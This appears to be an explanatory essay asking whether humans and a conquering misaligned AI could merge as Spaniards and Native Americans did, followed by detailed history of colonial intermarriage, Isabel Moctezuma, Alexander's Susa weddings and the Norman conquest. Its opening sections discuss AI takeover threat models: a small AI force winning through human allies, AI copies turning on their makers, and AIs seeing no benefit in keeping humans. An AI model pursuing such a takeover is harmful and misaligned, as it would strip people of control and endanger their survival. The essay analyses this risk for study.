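# Intermarriage and cultural fusion after conquest, and whether people and AI could fuse in a comparable way

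## What is the argument about fusion, conquest and AI?

In a conquest, outsiders take a people's land and government by force. Many conquests killed vast numbers of people, yet the two sides ended up living as one society because they had children together, came to share a church or a body of law, or both. Fusion is when two populations or societies become one in this way.

Spanish America is the best-known case. Between 1519 and 1572, Spanish expeditions brought down the Aztec empire in Mexico and the Inca empire in the Andes. War, forced labour and above all epidemic disease killed most of the native population over the following generations. Yet millions of people alive today descend from both the Spaniards and the people they conquered. The usual word for this is mestizaje, which refers both to the mixing of Europeans, Native Americans and Africans and to the later ideology that celebrated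 it.

Writers on AI risk have looked to the same conquests to see what a takeover by misaligned AI might be like, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers and users do not want. One reply is that the precedent is too mild, because conquered peoples could often live on by joining their conquerors, and people cannot have children with software. If that difference matters, anyone who reasons from the conquistadors to AI will underestimate how bad losing to AI would be.

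### What losing can mean

People often use "extinction" loosely for several different fates. Biological extinction is the death of every member of a population, with no surviving descendants. A people is lost when its name, language and institutions disappear, though it may have many descendants. A subjugated group survives and keeps some of its identity, but others rule it and often take its labour. Fusion can follow subjugation, and it can also cause the loss of a people, since descendants who speak the conquerors' language and use their names may no longer think of themselves as belonging to the older group. A mixed population can therefore number many millions even though every conquered people among its ancestors has disappeared as a distinct group.

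The outcomes of past conquests span this whole range. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel compares several cases, partly with AI in mind. The Mexica, the people at the centre of the Aztec empire, lost their state, a great many lives and much of their culture. Their old enemies the Tlaxcalans sided with the Spanish and got somewhat better jobs under colonial rule, exemptions from tribute, and the right to bear arms and keep their original names. The Māori lost the vast majority of their land in New Zealand but remained a cohesive people with some legal standing, partly through the Treaty of Waitangi, which many chiefs signed with the British Crown. The British treated Australia as terra nullius, or nobody's land, and its Aboriginal peoples fared noticeably worse than the Māori. Zabel describes what happened in Tasmania as close to genocide.

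She is a lay reader of this history, and her account of Mexico started from a novel, so the essay is weak evidence about causes. But it does show that the word "conquered" can leave out much of what happened.

### Why the conquistadors

The comparison with AI began as an answer to doubts that a new AI system could overpower everybody else without some godlike invention, since it would presumably start out in one laboratory with little money and no army. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small forces with modest advantages had done something similar before.

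Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in a region where the Aztec empire ruled several million people. He allied with groups that resented Aztec rule and took the emperor hostage in his own palace, then had to return to the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521, after smallpox had spread through the country, and took the city. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting and seized him there. Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the Portuguese seizure of the main ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles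 his opponents had more gunpowder and cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world even if it holds a tiny fraction of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies, knows little about the place when it begins, and is divided by infighting. He doubts that equipment alone explains the Spanish and Portuguese victories. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have taken Mexico even if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them. He guesses that the missing factor was experience, since the Spaniards and Portuguese had practised on the Canary Islands and the African coast, while the people they met had never dealt with such visitors. On this argument, an AI system would need only an advantage about as large as the conquistadors', not miraculous weapons.

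Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is no historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, and he added a proviso that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories, he withdrew it. Afonso is his best support for that change, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese, though Afonso wanted harbours and never tried to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that he had not heard of Afonso when he began the essay, but predicted that a third such case would exist and went looking for it. That is some evidence against cherry-picking, but it does not show how often such ventures failed. When a listener later asked him about failures, he recalled perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered the Americas,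 found little and starved.

These arguments concern how a weaker-looking side can win, and have little to do with what happens to the losers afterwards, which is where fusion would occur. Still, the way the Spaniards won is relevant to the aftermath. By Kokotajlo's figures, the army that took Tenochtitlan had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. In his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, wins a battle, gains allies from the victory and uses them in the next one. One participant in the discussion of that talk added that the Spaniards did not at first speak the local languages, so they ruled through native elites and took over the existing tribute and labour systems. Conquerors in that position depended on the people they had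 conquered. An AI system that rose through human allies who followed its advice would also need people for a time, though that need might not last.

### The comment under Karnofsky's post

The claim that AI would be worse than the conquistadors appears most plainly in a short comment under a blog post. In that post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat all of humanity because there could be so many of them. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each.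 That many copies would be more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the United States armed forces.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not need to choose among these outcomes, since any of them would be a catastrophe. But the possibility of fusion depends on which of them happens, because an enslaved population has descendants and its position can change.

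A reader asked how such a population of AIs would differ from a human population with different goals, and whether collisions between civilisations had already given the world a preview. Karnofsky answered that the cases are quite analogous and that such collisions are often disastrous for the losers, but that with AI all of humanity could be the losing side. Another commenter agreed about the preview, naming the conquistadors, but argued that the losers of human wars often survive, perhaps as slaves or on the charity of sympathetic priests, because the winners judge that they gain more by keeping them than by killing them. Shortly after a defeat by AI, there would be "zero economic benefit to having humans around". AIs' values would also probably differ from people's more than any two human groups' values differ from each other, so there is less reason to expect pity.

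According to a third reply in the thread, even a brutal human dictator is restrained by his need for a planet where humans can live, but AI systems need different things to survive and might not mind making the planet uninhabitable for humans.

The contrast is a few sentences of assertion, with no cases to support it. Zabel's comparison gives it some support. She thinks the Māori did better than Aboriginal Australians partly because the British found them more valuable as trading partners, as one would expect if being useful protects a people. But the Māori also had muskets, strong fortifications and chiefs with whom the Crown could negotiate, and Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when humanitarian feeling at home was stronger. A comparison of two countries isn't enough to separate these causes. The argument also depends heavily on the word "shortly" in the comment.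 Someone else under the same post pointed out that AIs gain nothing from a victory in which the power stations fail and the AIs die too. On this view, they would need robots before a victory was worth having, whether they meant to replace people or enslave them, and such robots would take a long time to make. If so, the need for human labour would delay a takeover more than it would protect people after one.

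### The argument in steps

The commenter under Karnofsky's post mentions neither marriage nor children. The version in which they are central is longer, and it goes through these steps:

1. Many conquests ended in fusion.
2. Fusion helped the conquered to survive.
3. Fusion rested on shared biology and shared social instincts. The two sides could have children together, and they were able to grow attached to spouses, kin and fellow believers.
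4. AI systems lack that biology and those instincts.
5. Nothing else between people and AI would do the same work.

The conclusion is that the record of human conquest understates how badly people would fare if misaligned AI conquered them. The five steps give no reason to think AI is more likely to attack or to win, which are the questions Kokotajlo's essay bears on.

Each step can be doubted separately, and the consequences depend on which one is wrong. If fusion was rare, or did little to keep anyone alive, then a lack of fusion with AI would not deprive people of much protection, and conquest is a fair guide, at least in this respect. Step 2 needs particular care because the causation may run the other way. Where a large native population survived the epidemics and wars, there were people left to marry, so fusion may be more a result of survival than a cause of it.

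Another possibility is that fusion did protect people but can work without shared biology. Conquerors and conquered have also come together through law, religious conversion and common institutions, and some of these ties might be possible with AI. If so, the comparison with conquest understates the risk from AI only to the extent that these ties are weaker than kinship.

Barnett is the clearest example of someone who would reject step 5. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says it is unlikely that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to press for legal rights, get jobs, and trade their labour for property within existing institutions, and since trade benefits both sides, he thinks people may well end up better off. This would be fusion through shared institutions,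 without shared descendants. But it would not involve a conquest, so even if Barnett is right about how AI will enter society, his forecast does not cover how people would fare under AI systems that had already conquered them.

The contest also might not have two sides. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that different companies' AI systems would have no obvious reason to trust one another, and that each company would use some of its AI to monitor the rest. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post that works through Karnofsky's numbers, tentatively criticises the picture of hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employer for leaving out geopolitics. Kokotajlo would answer that the conquistadors were also divided, and won while fighting each other. Division among the winners might even make fusion easier for the losers, who could find patrons among the factions, as the Tlaxcalans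 did for a while. But Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with native allies.

Either the economic or the marriage version of the argument could be true without the other. A conqueror who spares people for their labour has a reason to do so for as long as it is profitable, and he can keep them in subjugation for centuries without any fusion. Marriage may protect the conquered in a different way. Once a conqueror has children with a conquered woman, some of the conquered are his own family, and he may want them to inherit whether or not they are useful to anyone. This protection could outlast a collapse in the price of labour, which the commenter expects AI to cause. If the marriage version is true, it is the more interesting of the two, and the lack of kinship between people and AI would be a loss in addition to the economic one.

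But the argument needs evidence, which the comment does not supply, that unions between conquerors and conquered were common, that the fathers recognised the children as theirs, and that the unions made the mothers' communities safer, not only the children. Zabel's list of what helped weaker peoples includes a small gap in technology, quick adoption of the newcomers' tools, good coordination, the power to impose costs, value as a trading partner, knowledge of the other side, and the conquerors' beliefs, but not marriage.

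## How did marriage and concubinage mix Spaniards and Native Americans?

Spaniards and Native Americans had children together from the first years of contact, mostly outside church marriage. Church marriages between Spanish men and native noblewomen are much better documented, because the brides brought land and tribute that families fought over in court. Historians know far less about the captives, servants and village women who bore most of the first mestizos, as Spaniards called people with one Spanish and one native parent.

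### Allies' daughters, captives and servants

The early expeditions were almost entirely male. In Peter Boyd-Bowman's counts of recorded emigrants, women made up about 6 per cent of those who left Spain before 1540 and over a quarter in the 1560s and 1570s. In Mexico, Spaniards first acquired native women through diplomacy. After a battle on the Tabasco coast in 1519, the defeated lords gave Cortés twenty women. One of them, Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called doña Marina, became his interpreter. Cortés first assigned her to one of his captains, then took her for himself and had a son with her, Martín.

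A few months later the lords of Tlaxcala made peace with Cortés and offered him their daughters. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition who wrote his chronicle decades afterwards, reports that the lords wanted grandchildren by the Spaniards, so that the two sides would be kin. Cortés pressed them to give up their gods, and when they refused he settled for baptising the women. He gave the lord Xicoténcatl's daughter, baptised as Luisa, to Pedro de Alvarado, and other women to other captains. Luisa and Alvarado had two children, and in 1621 one of their great-grandsons entered the Order of Santiago, a Spanish military order reserved for nobles (Vicens Hualde, 2025, *Formación de las élites sociales novohispanas en una sociedad mestiza (S. XVI)*). Alvarado later married two Spanish noblewomen.

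The lords had reason to expect more in return for such a gift than Alvarado gave. Kalyuta (2009), in *La casa y propiedad de un señor mexica*, describes how the rulers of the neighbouring Mexica took many wives from allied and dependent towns, and how the sons and daughters of those marriages later became the towns' rulers or their rulers' consorts. For people who practised politics this way, handing over a daughter created a claim on the son-in-law, but the Spaniards could take the woman and the alliance without accepting that claim.

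Spaniards also took women by force. During the campaign against the Mexica, soldiers enslaved and branded captives, and Díaz recalls the men's complaints that officers took the best-looking women before the spoils were shared out. After the war, Spaniards got a steadier supply of labour through the encomienda, a grant of the tribute and work of named native communities. Women from those communities spun, wove and ground maize. Some served in Spanish houses, and those who lived there were poorly placed to refuse a master's sexual demands.

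A shortage of Spanish women, the common explanation for this mixing, doesn't explain why so few Spanish men married the native women they lived with, even though Church and Crown allowed such marriages. The social anthropologist Stolcke also rejects this explanation in *Conquered Women*. She argues that there was no shortage by the middle of the sixteenth century, since colonists were already founding convents for Spaniards' daughters who had not found Spanish husbands. She sees rape and forced cohabitation as displays of the conquerors' power. Her evidence is good for the 1550s but weaker for the 1520s, when Spanish women really were few and scarcity could explain why Spanish men looked to native women.

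### What Church and Crown allowed

The Church forbade Christians to marry pagans, Jews or heretics, but Konetzke, in *Los mestizos en la legislación colonial*, points out that its law did not bar marriage on the basis of descent. A priest could therefore marry a baptized native woman to a Spaniard. In Spain, however, many people looked down on marriage with converts, and guilds, cathedral chapters and town councils were beginning to demand "purity of blood", proof that a person had no Jewish or Muslim ancestors. The Crown put Native Americans in a different class, because they had never known Christianity and so had never rejected it. It had already treated the Canary Islanders that way, and Spanish nobles there had married into the islands' princely families until the native nobility merged into their own.

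The first rules came from Hispaniola, where the Spanish colony began. Under pressure from Franciscan friars, the governor, Nicolás de Ovando, ordered Spaniards living with native women to marry them or leave them. The Crown's 1503 instructions had asked him only to have some Christian men marry native women and some Christian women marry native men, so that each side might teach the other and the natives learn the faith and European farming. The monarchs had a few model households in mind. In 1511 King Ferdinand told the next governor, Diego Colón, to encourage marriage without forcing anyone.

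A decree of October 1514 then gave Spaniards general permission to marry native women of the island, and an order in 1515 declared native men and women free to marry each other or Europeans. After this, officials had no legal ground for stopping a mixed marriage, and the children of one were legitimate and had the right to inherit. A man could still live with a woman without marrying her.

Some colonial plans treated marriage as a way to acquire native subjects. In 1516 Cardinal Cisneros, regent of Castile, instructed the friars he sent to the Caribbean that any Spaniard who married a cacica, or the heiress of a cacique, should become cacique himself. Cacique was a Caribbean word for a native lord, and a cacica was a lady of that rank. He wrote that this way all the caciques could "very soon" be Spaniards, and the Crown would save money. One friar objected that many men already married to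 cacicas were of low standing, and that it was improper to hand natives over to them. Colonists kept sending the Crown similar proposals. The spokesman of the settlers in Darién, on the Isthmus of Panama, argued that the husband of a cacique's daughter inherited the cacique's people, which would help pacify the country.

The Crown also wanted Spanish families. It repeatedly ordered colonists with wives in Spain to send for them, and Cortés gave his own men a year and a half to do so or lose their native labourers. Stolcke calls Cortés's conduct duplicitous, because he had a wife and was travelling with his native mistress. He acknowledged his son by Malintzin and then made her marry one of his soldiers.

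According to Stolcke, sixteenth-century law gave mestizos the same property rights as Spaniards but gradually closed the priesthood and public office to them. A decree of 1549 barred mestizos, mulattoes (people of African and European parentage) and illegitimate men from holding encomiendas or royal office without a special licence. Philip II banned the ordination of mestizos in 1568 and relaxed the ban twenty years later for those of legitimate birth. Local institutions could be stricter, and in 1679 the constitution of a seminary in Mexico excluded mestizos altogether. In practice, mestizos who were rich or well connected got licences, but unrecognised sons had no one to request one on their behalf.

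Until the 1770s the Church alone decided who could marry, and it generally resisted parents who tried to stop a match for reasons of rank or colour. Charles III changed this in Spain with the Pragmatic Sanction of 1776, which required people under 25 to get their parents' consent or risk losing their inheritance. He extended the law to the Americas in 1778, mentioning the "diversity of classes and castes" there, and civil courts took over the disputes. A decree of 1810 added that nobles and others of recognised purity of blood needed an official licence to marry blacks, mulattoes or members of other castes. The threat of disinheritance worked on families with property, but, as Stolcke says, people with nothing to inherit had little to lose by ignoring their parents.

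### Isabel Moctezuma and her lawsuit

Tecuichpotzin, a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, took the name Isabel at her baptism. Her age, which matters to any judgement about consent, is uncertain. A short biography by the New-York Historical Society says she was born in 1509 or 1510, which would make her about eleven during the war. Kalyuta found no document to support the 1510 date. One witness in Isabel's lawsuit, then about 85, remembered that her grandfather, the emperor Ahuitzotl, had been very fond of her. Ahuitzotl died around 1503, so Kalyuta thinks she was between 17 and 19 when Cortés arrived. One old man's memory is weak evidence for an exact age, but a Spanish veteran also described her in 1581 with a word then used for adolescent girls, so she was probably a teenager.

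Isabel had three native husbands before the city fell. The first was a close relative, an uncle according to a witness in her lawsuit and a cousin in the New-York Historical Society's account. The second was her father's brother Cuitláhuac, who succeeded Moctezuma, drove the Spaniards out and died of smallpox within months. The third was Cuauhtémoc, the last emperor. Kalyuta suggests that marrying Moctezuma's daughter helped each successor legitimise his position.

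Spanish soldiers captured Isabel and Cuauhtémoc in August 1521 as they tried to escape from the besieged city. Isabel lived in Cortés's house for most of the next five years. He had her instructed in Christianity, but nobody taught her to read or write. Cortés had Cuauhtémoc hanged in 1525, and in June 1526 he married Isabel to his comrade Alonso de Grado. Her dowry, which Cortés described as hers in perpetuity, was the lordship of Tacuba, the Spanish name for Tlacopan, a former partner of the Mexica in their empire. He put the grant at 1,220 houses, 120 of them in Tlacopan and the rest in its dependent settlements.

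He wrote in the deed that he was doing this because Moctezuma had accepted the Spanish king's rule and had died trying to protect the Spaniards, and because Isabel was Moctezuma's principal legitimate heir. This account suited both parties, since it presented the conquest as a voluntary transfer of power and Isabel as the daughter of a loyal vassal. But the native leaders of Tlacopan were furious at losing their dependent settlements and campaigned to get them back. Isabel lost the property for a short time around 1530.

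Grado died within about a year. Isabel moved back into Cortés's house and was soon pregnant by him. Before the child was born in 1528, he married Isabel to another conquistador, Pedro Gallego de Andrade. Cortés acknowledged the daughter, Leonor Cortés Moctezuma, but did not formally legitimise her, and he had one of his aides bring her up. In 1546 the son-in-law of one of Isabel's half-sisters told a court that Cortés had given Isabel Tacuba because he was fond of her and had a daughter by her. The son-in-law was a rival for the inheritance, and his dates are wrong, since Cortés granted Tacuba about two years before Leonor was born.

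Isabel had a son with Gallego, Juan de Andrade, and was widowed again by 1531. She then married Juan Cano de Saavedra, a conquistador from a well-placed family in Extremadura, and had five more children. Kalyuta thinks she may have chosen both husbands. This is hard to believe about Gallego, since she was pregnant by Cortés and living in his house when they married. She more plausibly chose Cano, because by then she had an income, a famous name and no guardian. Castilian law treated women, and natives too, as permanent minors in court, so she needed a husband who could plead for her.

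Cano did so for decades. In 1546 he petitioned in Isabel's name for the return of everything her parents had owned, and between 1548 and 1553 the high court of New Spain put 39 questions to 29 witnesses. The questions covered the legitimacy of her parents' marriage and her own birth, her father's private lands, her mother's dowry, Isabel's right to inherit, her claim to the site of the viceroy's residence, and Moctezuma's friendly welcome of Cortés. Her own Spanish marriages were not at issue. In 1532 documents, the couple had listed 15 towns as Moctezuma's patrimony. By the time of the lawsuit, the list had grown to 117 towns and plots of land.

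Kalyuta's study of the witnesses shows that Cano picked them carefully. All were men, most had been adults in 1519, and 16 had been servants of the royal household. Seventeen said they had attended the wedding of Isabel's parents. The only close relative to testify was her uncle don Juan Achica, and his testimony hurt the case. He said that the lands belonged to the whole royal lineage, that Moctezuma had managed them and shared out their produce, and that nobody could sell or divide them. Achica was poor and wanted some of the same towns. Still, his account fits other descriptions of Mexica landholding better than the language of private property does, and Spanish interpreters and copyists helped shape that language. To win in a Spanish court, Isabel had to describe her family as if they had been Spanish lords.

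Isabel died in 1550. Six years later the court ruled that the estates were her rightful inheritance, but that the Crown could not return them because the people who now held them would be greatly discontented to lose them.

Isabel's children kept Tacuba. In her will she left most of it to Juan de Andrade, divided the remainder among her three sons by Cano, and ordered the release of her native slaves. She did not name Leonor, though Leonor received a share of what remained. *Doña Isabel Moctezuma, Tecuichpotzin (1509-1551)* (1994), a biographical article, takes the omission as a sign that Isabel had little love for Leonor, but this is a guess. Leonor married Juanes de Tolosa, a rich Basque who helped found the mining town of Zacatecas. Several of Isabel's descendants entered the military orders, and her encomienda eventually passed to the dukes of Abrantes, in Spain. The Online Archive of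 California's *Collection of Moctezuma family inheritance documents, 1661-1876* records payments for it until the 1830s, after Mexico's independence, and a Mexican government pension to her descendants until 1933.

The marriages greatly benefited one family. But that family's income came from the labour and tribute of other native people, and there is no record that the marriages protected them.

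### Francisca Pizarro, Beatriz Clara Coya and Garcilaso

Spaniards in Peru made similar use of the Inca royal family. The emperor Atahualpa gave his half-sister Quispe Sisa, later called doña Inés, to Francisco Pizarro, who had two children with her but never married her. He later arranged for her to marry a man in his service, as Cortés had done with Malintzin. Pizarro had their daughter Francisca, born in 1534, legitimised by royal decree, and after his murder in 1541 she was one of the richest heiresses in Peru. Soon after putting down a rebellion led by her uncle Gonzalo, the Crown sent her to Spain. In 1552 she married another uncle, Hernando Pizarro, who was in prison and more than thirty years older than she was. The marriage reunited the Pizarro fortune, and the couple spent some of it on a palace in Trujillo, the family's home town.

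Beatriz Clara Coya inherited lands in the Yucay valley near Cuzco that the Crown had given her father, Sayri Túpac, for leaving the last independent Inca state and accepting Spanish rule. While she was still a child, a Spaniard named Cristóbal Maldonado tried to secure her estate by marrying her, by force according to his accusers, and the authorities broke up the match. They then offered her as a bride for the son of the reigning Inca, in a treaty meant to draw him out of the mountains. When the treaty collapsed, the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, promised her to Martín García de Loyola, the captain who captured the last Inca ruler, her uncle Túpac Amaru, in 1572. Litigation delayed the marriage for many years. The couple's daughter later became a marquise and married into the Borja family. A well-known painting shows the parents' and daughter's weddings side by side. Vicens Hualde sees in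 it an elite formed by marriage, but it could equally show a captain receiving his reward.

Garcilaso de la Vega, born in Cuzco in 1539, left his own account. His father was a Spanish captain and his mother, Chimpu Ocllo, was a niece of the emperor Huayna Capac. They lived together for about ten years, until his father married a Spanish woman and Chimpu Ocllo married a Spaniard of lower rank. Garcilaso grew up speaking Quechua with his mother's relatives and learning Latin with the sons of other conquistadors. In 1560 he went to Spain with money his father had left him to study there. He asked the Crown to reward his father's services and return his mother's property, but the Crown refused because his father had once helped a rebel. He became a soldier and then a writer, published a history of the Incas in 1609, and wrote that he was proud to call himself a mestizo.

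The parties to these unions wanted different things. Spanish men wanted tribute, land and rank. In petitions for royal favours they listed marriage to a native noblewoman among their merits, and the Crown rewarded them with coats of arms, land and jurisdiction over towns. Native lords who gave daughters wanted allies. An heiress such as Isabel could benefit from a husband who knew the courts. The Crown wanted peaceful provinces and no rival dynasties. In Mexico, Isabel's half-brother Pedro renounced any claim to the kingdom in his will. Royal officials promised his son Diego Luis 100,000 ducats a year in Spain. He never received the money, but he married a Spanish lady of the court.

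Unions between native men and Spanish women were much rarer. Few Spanish women came, and Vicens Hualde adds that noble native men generally preferred wives raised in their own traditions. Schools that the Spaniards opened for native noblemen's daughters in the 1530s and 1540s had closed by 1545, possibly because of this preference.

### Consent, and the word "marriage"

Most of these women left no surviving statement of what they wanted. Sousa notes in *The Woman Who Turned Into a Jaguar* that men wrote all the surviving sources from the period, and that most of those she uses date from at least two generations after the conquest. Women do speak in wills, petitions and court testimony, sometimes at odds with what priests and judges expected of them. But in those records they are mostly defending property or complaining about husbands, years after the first unions.

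Bernal Díaz comes closest to describing a choice by Native women. After the fall of the Mexica capital, he says, Cuauhtémoc asked the Spaniards to return noblewomen they had carried off. Cortés allowed the women's families to search the soldiers' quarters. Many of the women hid or refused to leave, some were already pregnant, and only three went home. If this happened as Díaz tells it, some women preferred to stay. But he was one of the soldiers, and a pregnant captive whose city lay in ruins had few good alternatives, so her refusal to go home may reflect that as well as her feelings.

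Isabel's relations with Cortés raise the same difficulty. The 1994 biographical article calls the union imposed, while the New-York Historical Society says there is no way of knowing whether it was consensual. Both judgements can be right, since nobody recorded what she wanted but the circumstances are clear. Cortés had brought down her people's state, executed her last native husband, and taken charge of her and her property.

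Some historians avoid the word "marriage" for many of these unions, partly because most had no church ceremony. The sources call them consensual, which Stolcke considers a euphemism. Even when there was a ceremony, the free consent that the Church required is often doubtful, and some priests themselves forced native women to have sex on the pretext of saving their souls. Native and Spanish ideas of marriage also differed. A Tlaxcalan lord may have believed that Alvarado was becoming his son-in-law, although under Spanish law he was not. Kalyuta argues that the Spanish term "legitimate wife" doesn't fit native marriages before the conquest well either, because a ruler had many recognised wives.

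Scholars also disagree about the women's reputations. In Mexico, Malintzin became a byword for betrayal, and the poet Octavio Paz treated her as a symbol of collaboration with the conquerors. Stolcke objects that this excuses Cortés. Vicens Hualde, writing about the elite, emphasises what native nobles gained and says they were in no way passive victims. The two scholars are largely describing different people. A cacica with an estate could bargain, and Vicens Hualde makes clear that nearly everything she reports concerns such families. On Stolcke's account, the mixed population grew mainly through the concubinage of white men with native and black women, who had no estates.

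### How the children were sorted

A mestizo child's prospects depended first on whether the father acknowledged the child, then on whether the parents were married. Vicens Hualde finds that among the elite, a legitimate mestizo had the same rights as a Spaniard and could hold an encomienda, inherit an estate and marry a Spanish noble. A powerful father could make up for illegitimacy. Cortés's son Martín entered the Order of Santiago in 1529 and served as a page to the future Philip II. Children who gained this standing were often separated from their mothers. The aide who raised Isabel's daughter Leonor also raised Martín.

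Few fathers did as much for their children as Cortés did. Children whose fathers did not claim them generally stayed with their mothers, and many grew up in native communities as natives. Others joined a growing mixed population in the towns, and because so many of them were illegitimate, Spaniards came to treat mixed ancestry itself as a sign of illegitimacy. As a result, mestizos were always open to suspicion under the law, even though the Crown recognised baptised natives as people of pure blood and confirmed the privileges of native nobles as late as the 1690s and 1730s.

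By the eighteenth century, officials and priests were using a long list of labels, including mestizo, mulatto, zambo for a person of African and native descent, and castizo for the child of a mestizo and a Spaniard. Painters produced sets of "caste paintings" that showed couples and their children, each with a label. People moved between these groups, although the word caste suggests they were fixed. Vicens Hualde describes individuals who called themselves natives to avoid the Inquisition or the higher parish fees that Spaniards paid, and mestizos to avoid tribute. Witnesses could classify the same man differently in a single document. A native man who passed as a mestizo might register his children as castizos, and his grandchildren could then be recorded as Spaniards.

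This mobility ran mostly in one direction, and the seminaries, licences and family lawsuits Stolcke describes show how much people valued reaching the top. Even the native aristocracy came to value Spanish ancestry. One noble family remarked that a relative's line differed in colour from the Moctezuma heirs "because he was a mestizo and they almost Spaniards".

### Mixing outside the family

Language and government mixed well beyond the families that had intermarried. A Spanish word for money, *tomín*, entered Nahuatl by about 1545, and *legítimo* arrived around the same time because people needed it for the new courts and weddings. Spaniards brought the Caribbean word *cacique* to Mexico and applied it to lords who had their own titles. They also adopted foods such as chocolate and tomatoes, along with their Nahuatl names. Native farmers took up wheat, pigs, sheep and chickens, and Spanish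 households ate tortillas made from maize that native women ground and cooked for them.

The religious exchange was lopsided. Friars often built their churches on the ruins of temples, and after the first decades most native people of highland Mexico lived in what Sousa calls a native-Christian setting. Older beliefs persisted, however. In 1684 a Zapotec man in Oaxaca, on trial for the assault that killed his wife, told the court that she had turned into a jaguar, but the Spanish judge did not believe him.

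The Spaniards kept relying on native elites, and the Crown recognised the rank of nobles who accepted baptism and the king's authority. From the mid-sixteenth century, native towns had Spanish-style councils of native noblemen, and the old ruling families generally held the chief posts. These nobles took the title don, rode horses and applied for coats of arms. The arms granted in 1562 to a ruler of Tlatelolco, the city beside the Mexica capital, show on one half an eagle between a maguey plant and a bow and arrows, and on the other the arms of the Spanish Mendoza family with the words *Ave Maria*.

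In the countryside, especially in the south, natives outnumbered Spaniards so heavily that few people had a Spanish relative. The natives paid tribute to the Spanish, attended a parish church and took their disputes to a Spanish-style council, but many kept their own languages at home.

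## What happened when other conquerors married the conquered?

In Spanish America a small number of newcomers, most of them men at first, had children with the people they conquered, and the newcomers' language and church became dominant. Other conquests ended differently. In England the conquerors' descendants came to call themselves English, in Iran the Mongols became Muslims, and in Virginia the colony banished white people who married natives. A common explanation is that a small, mostly male elite tends to mix with the conquered or disappear among them, while settlers who arrive in families tend to push the older population aside. Six well-known cases only partly fit this pattern.

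### Alexander's officers at Susa

In 324 BC, after conquering the Persian empire, Alexander the Great held a mass wedding at Susa, one of its capitals. The fullest surviving account is *Arrian on the weddings in Susa*, a passage by a Greek historian who wrote more than four centuries later but used memoirs by men who had served with Alexander. Alexander married the eldest daughter of Darius, the defeated Persian king, and according to one of those memoirs he also married a daughter of an earlier king. He was already married to Roxane, from Bactria in Central Asia. He gave another daughter of Darius to his closest friend, Hephaestion, so that their children would be cousins, and he matched about eighty officers in all with Persian and Median noblewomen.

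The couples married by Persian custom. The grooms sat in order, the brides came and sat beside them, and each groom took his bride's hand and kissed her. Alexander provided the dowries. He also called for a list of the Macedonians who had already married Asian women, and gave wedding presents to the more than 10,000 men on it. Plutarch's *Life of Alexander* describes a feast at which each of 9,000 guests received a gold cup.

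Every groom Arrian names was Macedonian or Greek, and he mentions no Persian nobleman who married a Macedonian woman, so the children would have belonged to the conquerors' families. Some historians have nevertheless credited Alexander with a policy of fusing the two peoples. *Alexander and the Iranians* (1980), an article in the *Journal of Hellenic Studies*, says this theory still flourished after critics had discredited similar ones, such as the belief that Alexander dreamed of the brotherhood of man. Arrian's list suggests that Alexander had the narrower aim of tying the old royal family and nobility to the few dozen men who would govern the empire.

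Alexander died the following year. The modern introduction to Arrian's passage says that nearly all the marriages ended in divorce, and many historians have repeated this. Van Oppen De Ruiter disputes it in *The Susa Marriages* (2014). He argues that Alexander's successors had no reason to abandon their Asian wives, even when they married other women, and that the brides are missing from the later record because ancient authors found nothing about them worth reporting. He attributes the mistake partly to an assumption that Macedonians took one wife at a time.

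The few known fates support his caution. Arrian identifies nine of the brides. Roxane had Darius's eldest daughter murdered soon after Alexander's death. The general Craterus parted from his wife, Amastris, to marry the daughter of the regent of Macedonia, and Amastris married a Greek ruler on the Black Sea. Seleucus kept his wife Apama, the daughter of a Central Asian warlord, and Miletus was still honouring her about twenty-five years after the wedding. For most of the others there is no evidence either way, so nobody can say what share of the marriages lasted.

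Historians know even less about the soldiers' families, although there were far more of them. Later in 324 Alexander discharged about 10,000 veterans and told them to leave their Asian wives and children behind, to avoid quarrels with their families at home. He promised to bring up the boys as Macedonian soldiers but died before he could.

Seleucus and Apama's son Antiochus inherited an empire that stretched from Syria into Central Asia. All the later kings of the dynasty descended from Apama, so the royal family had mixed ancestry. But Greeks and Macedonians held most of the high offices, and the kings founded Greek cities and filled them with immigrants.

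### The Normans in England

William, duke of Normandy, invaded England in 1066, and his army killed King Harold and many of the English nobility at Hastings. *The Norman conquest*, on the British educational website Our Migration Story, puts that army at 5,000 to 8,000 men, in a country of 1.5 to 2 million people. By 1086, when William's officials compiled the Domesday Book survey, Frenchmen held most of the land. Gillingham (2005), in *Problems of Integration within the Lands Ruled by the Norman and Angevin Kings of England*, considers the almost total dispossession of the old elite unparalleled in European history.

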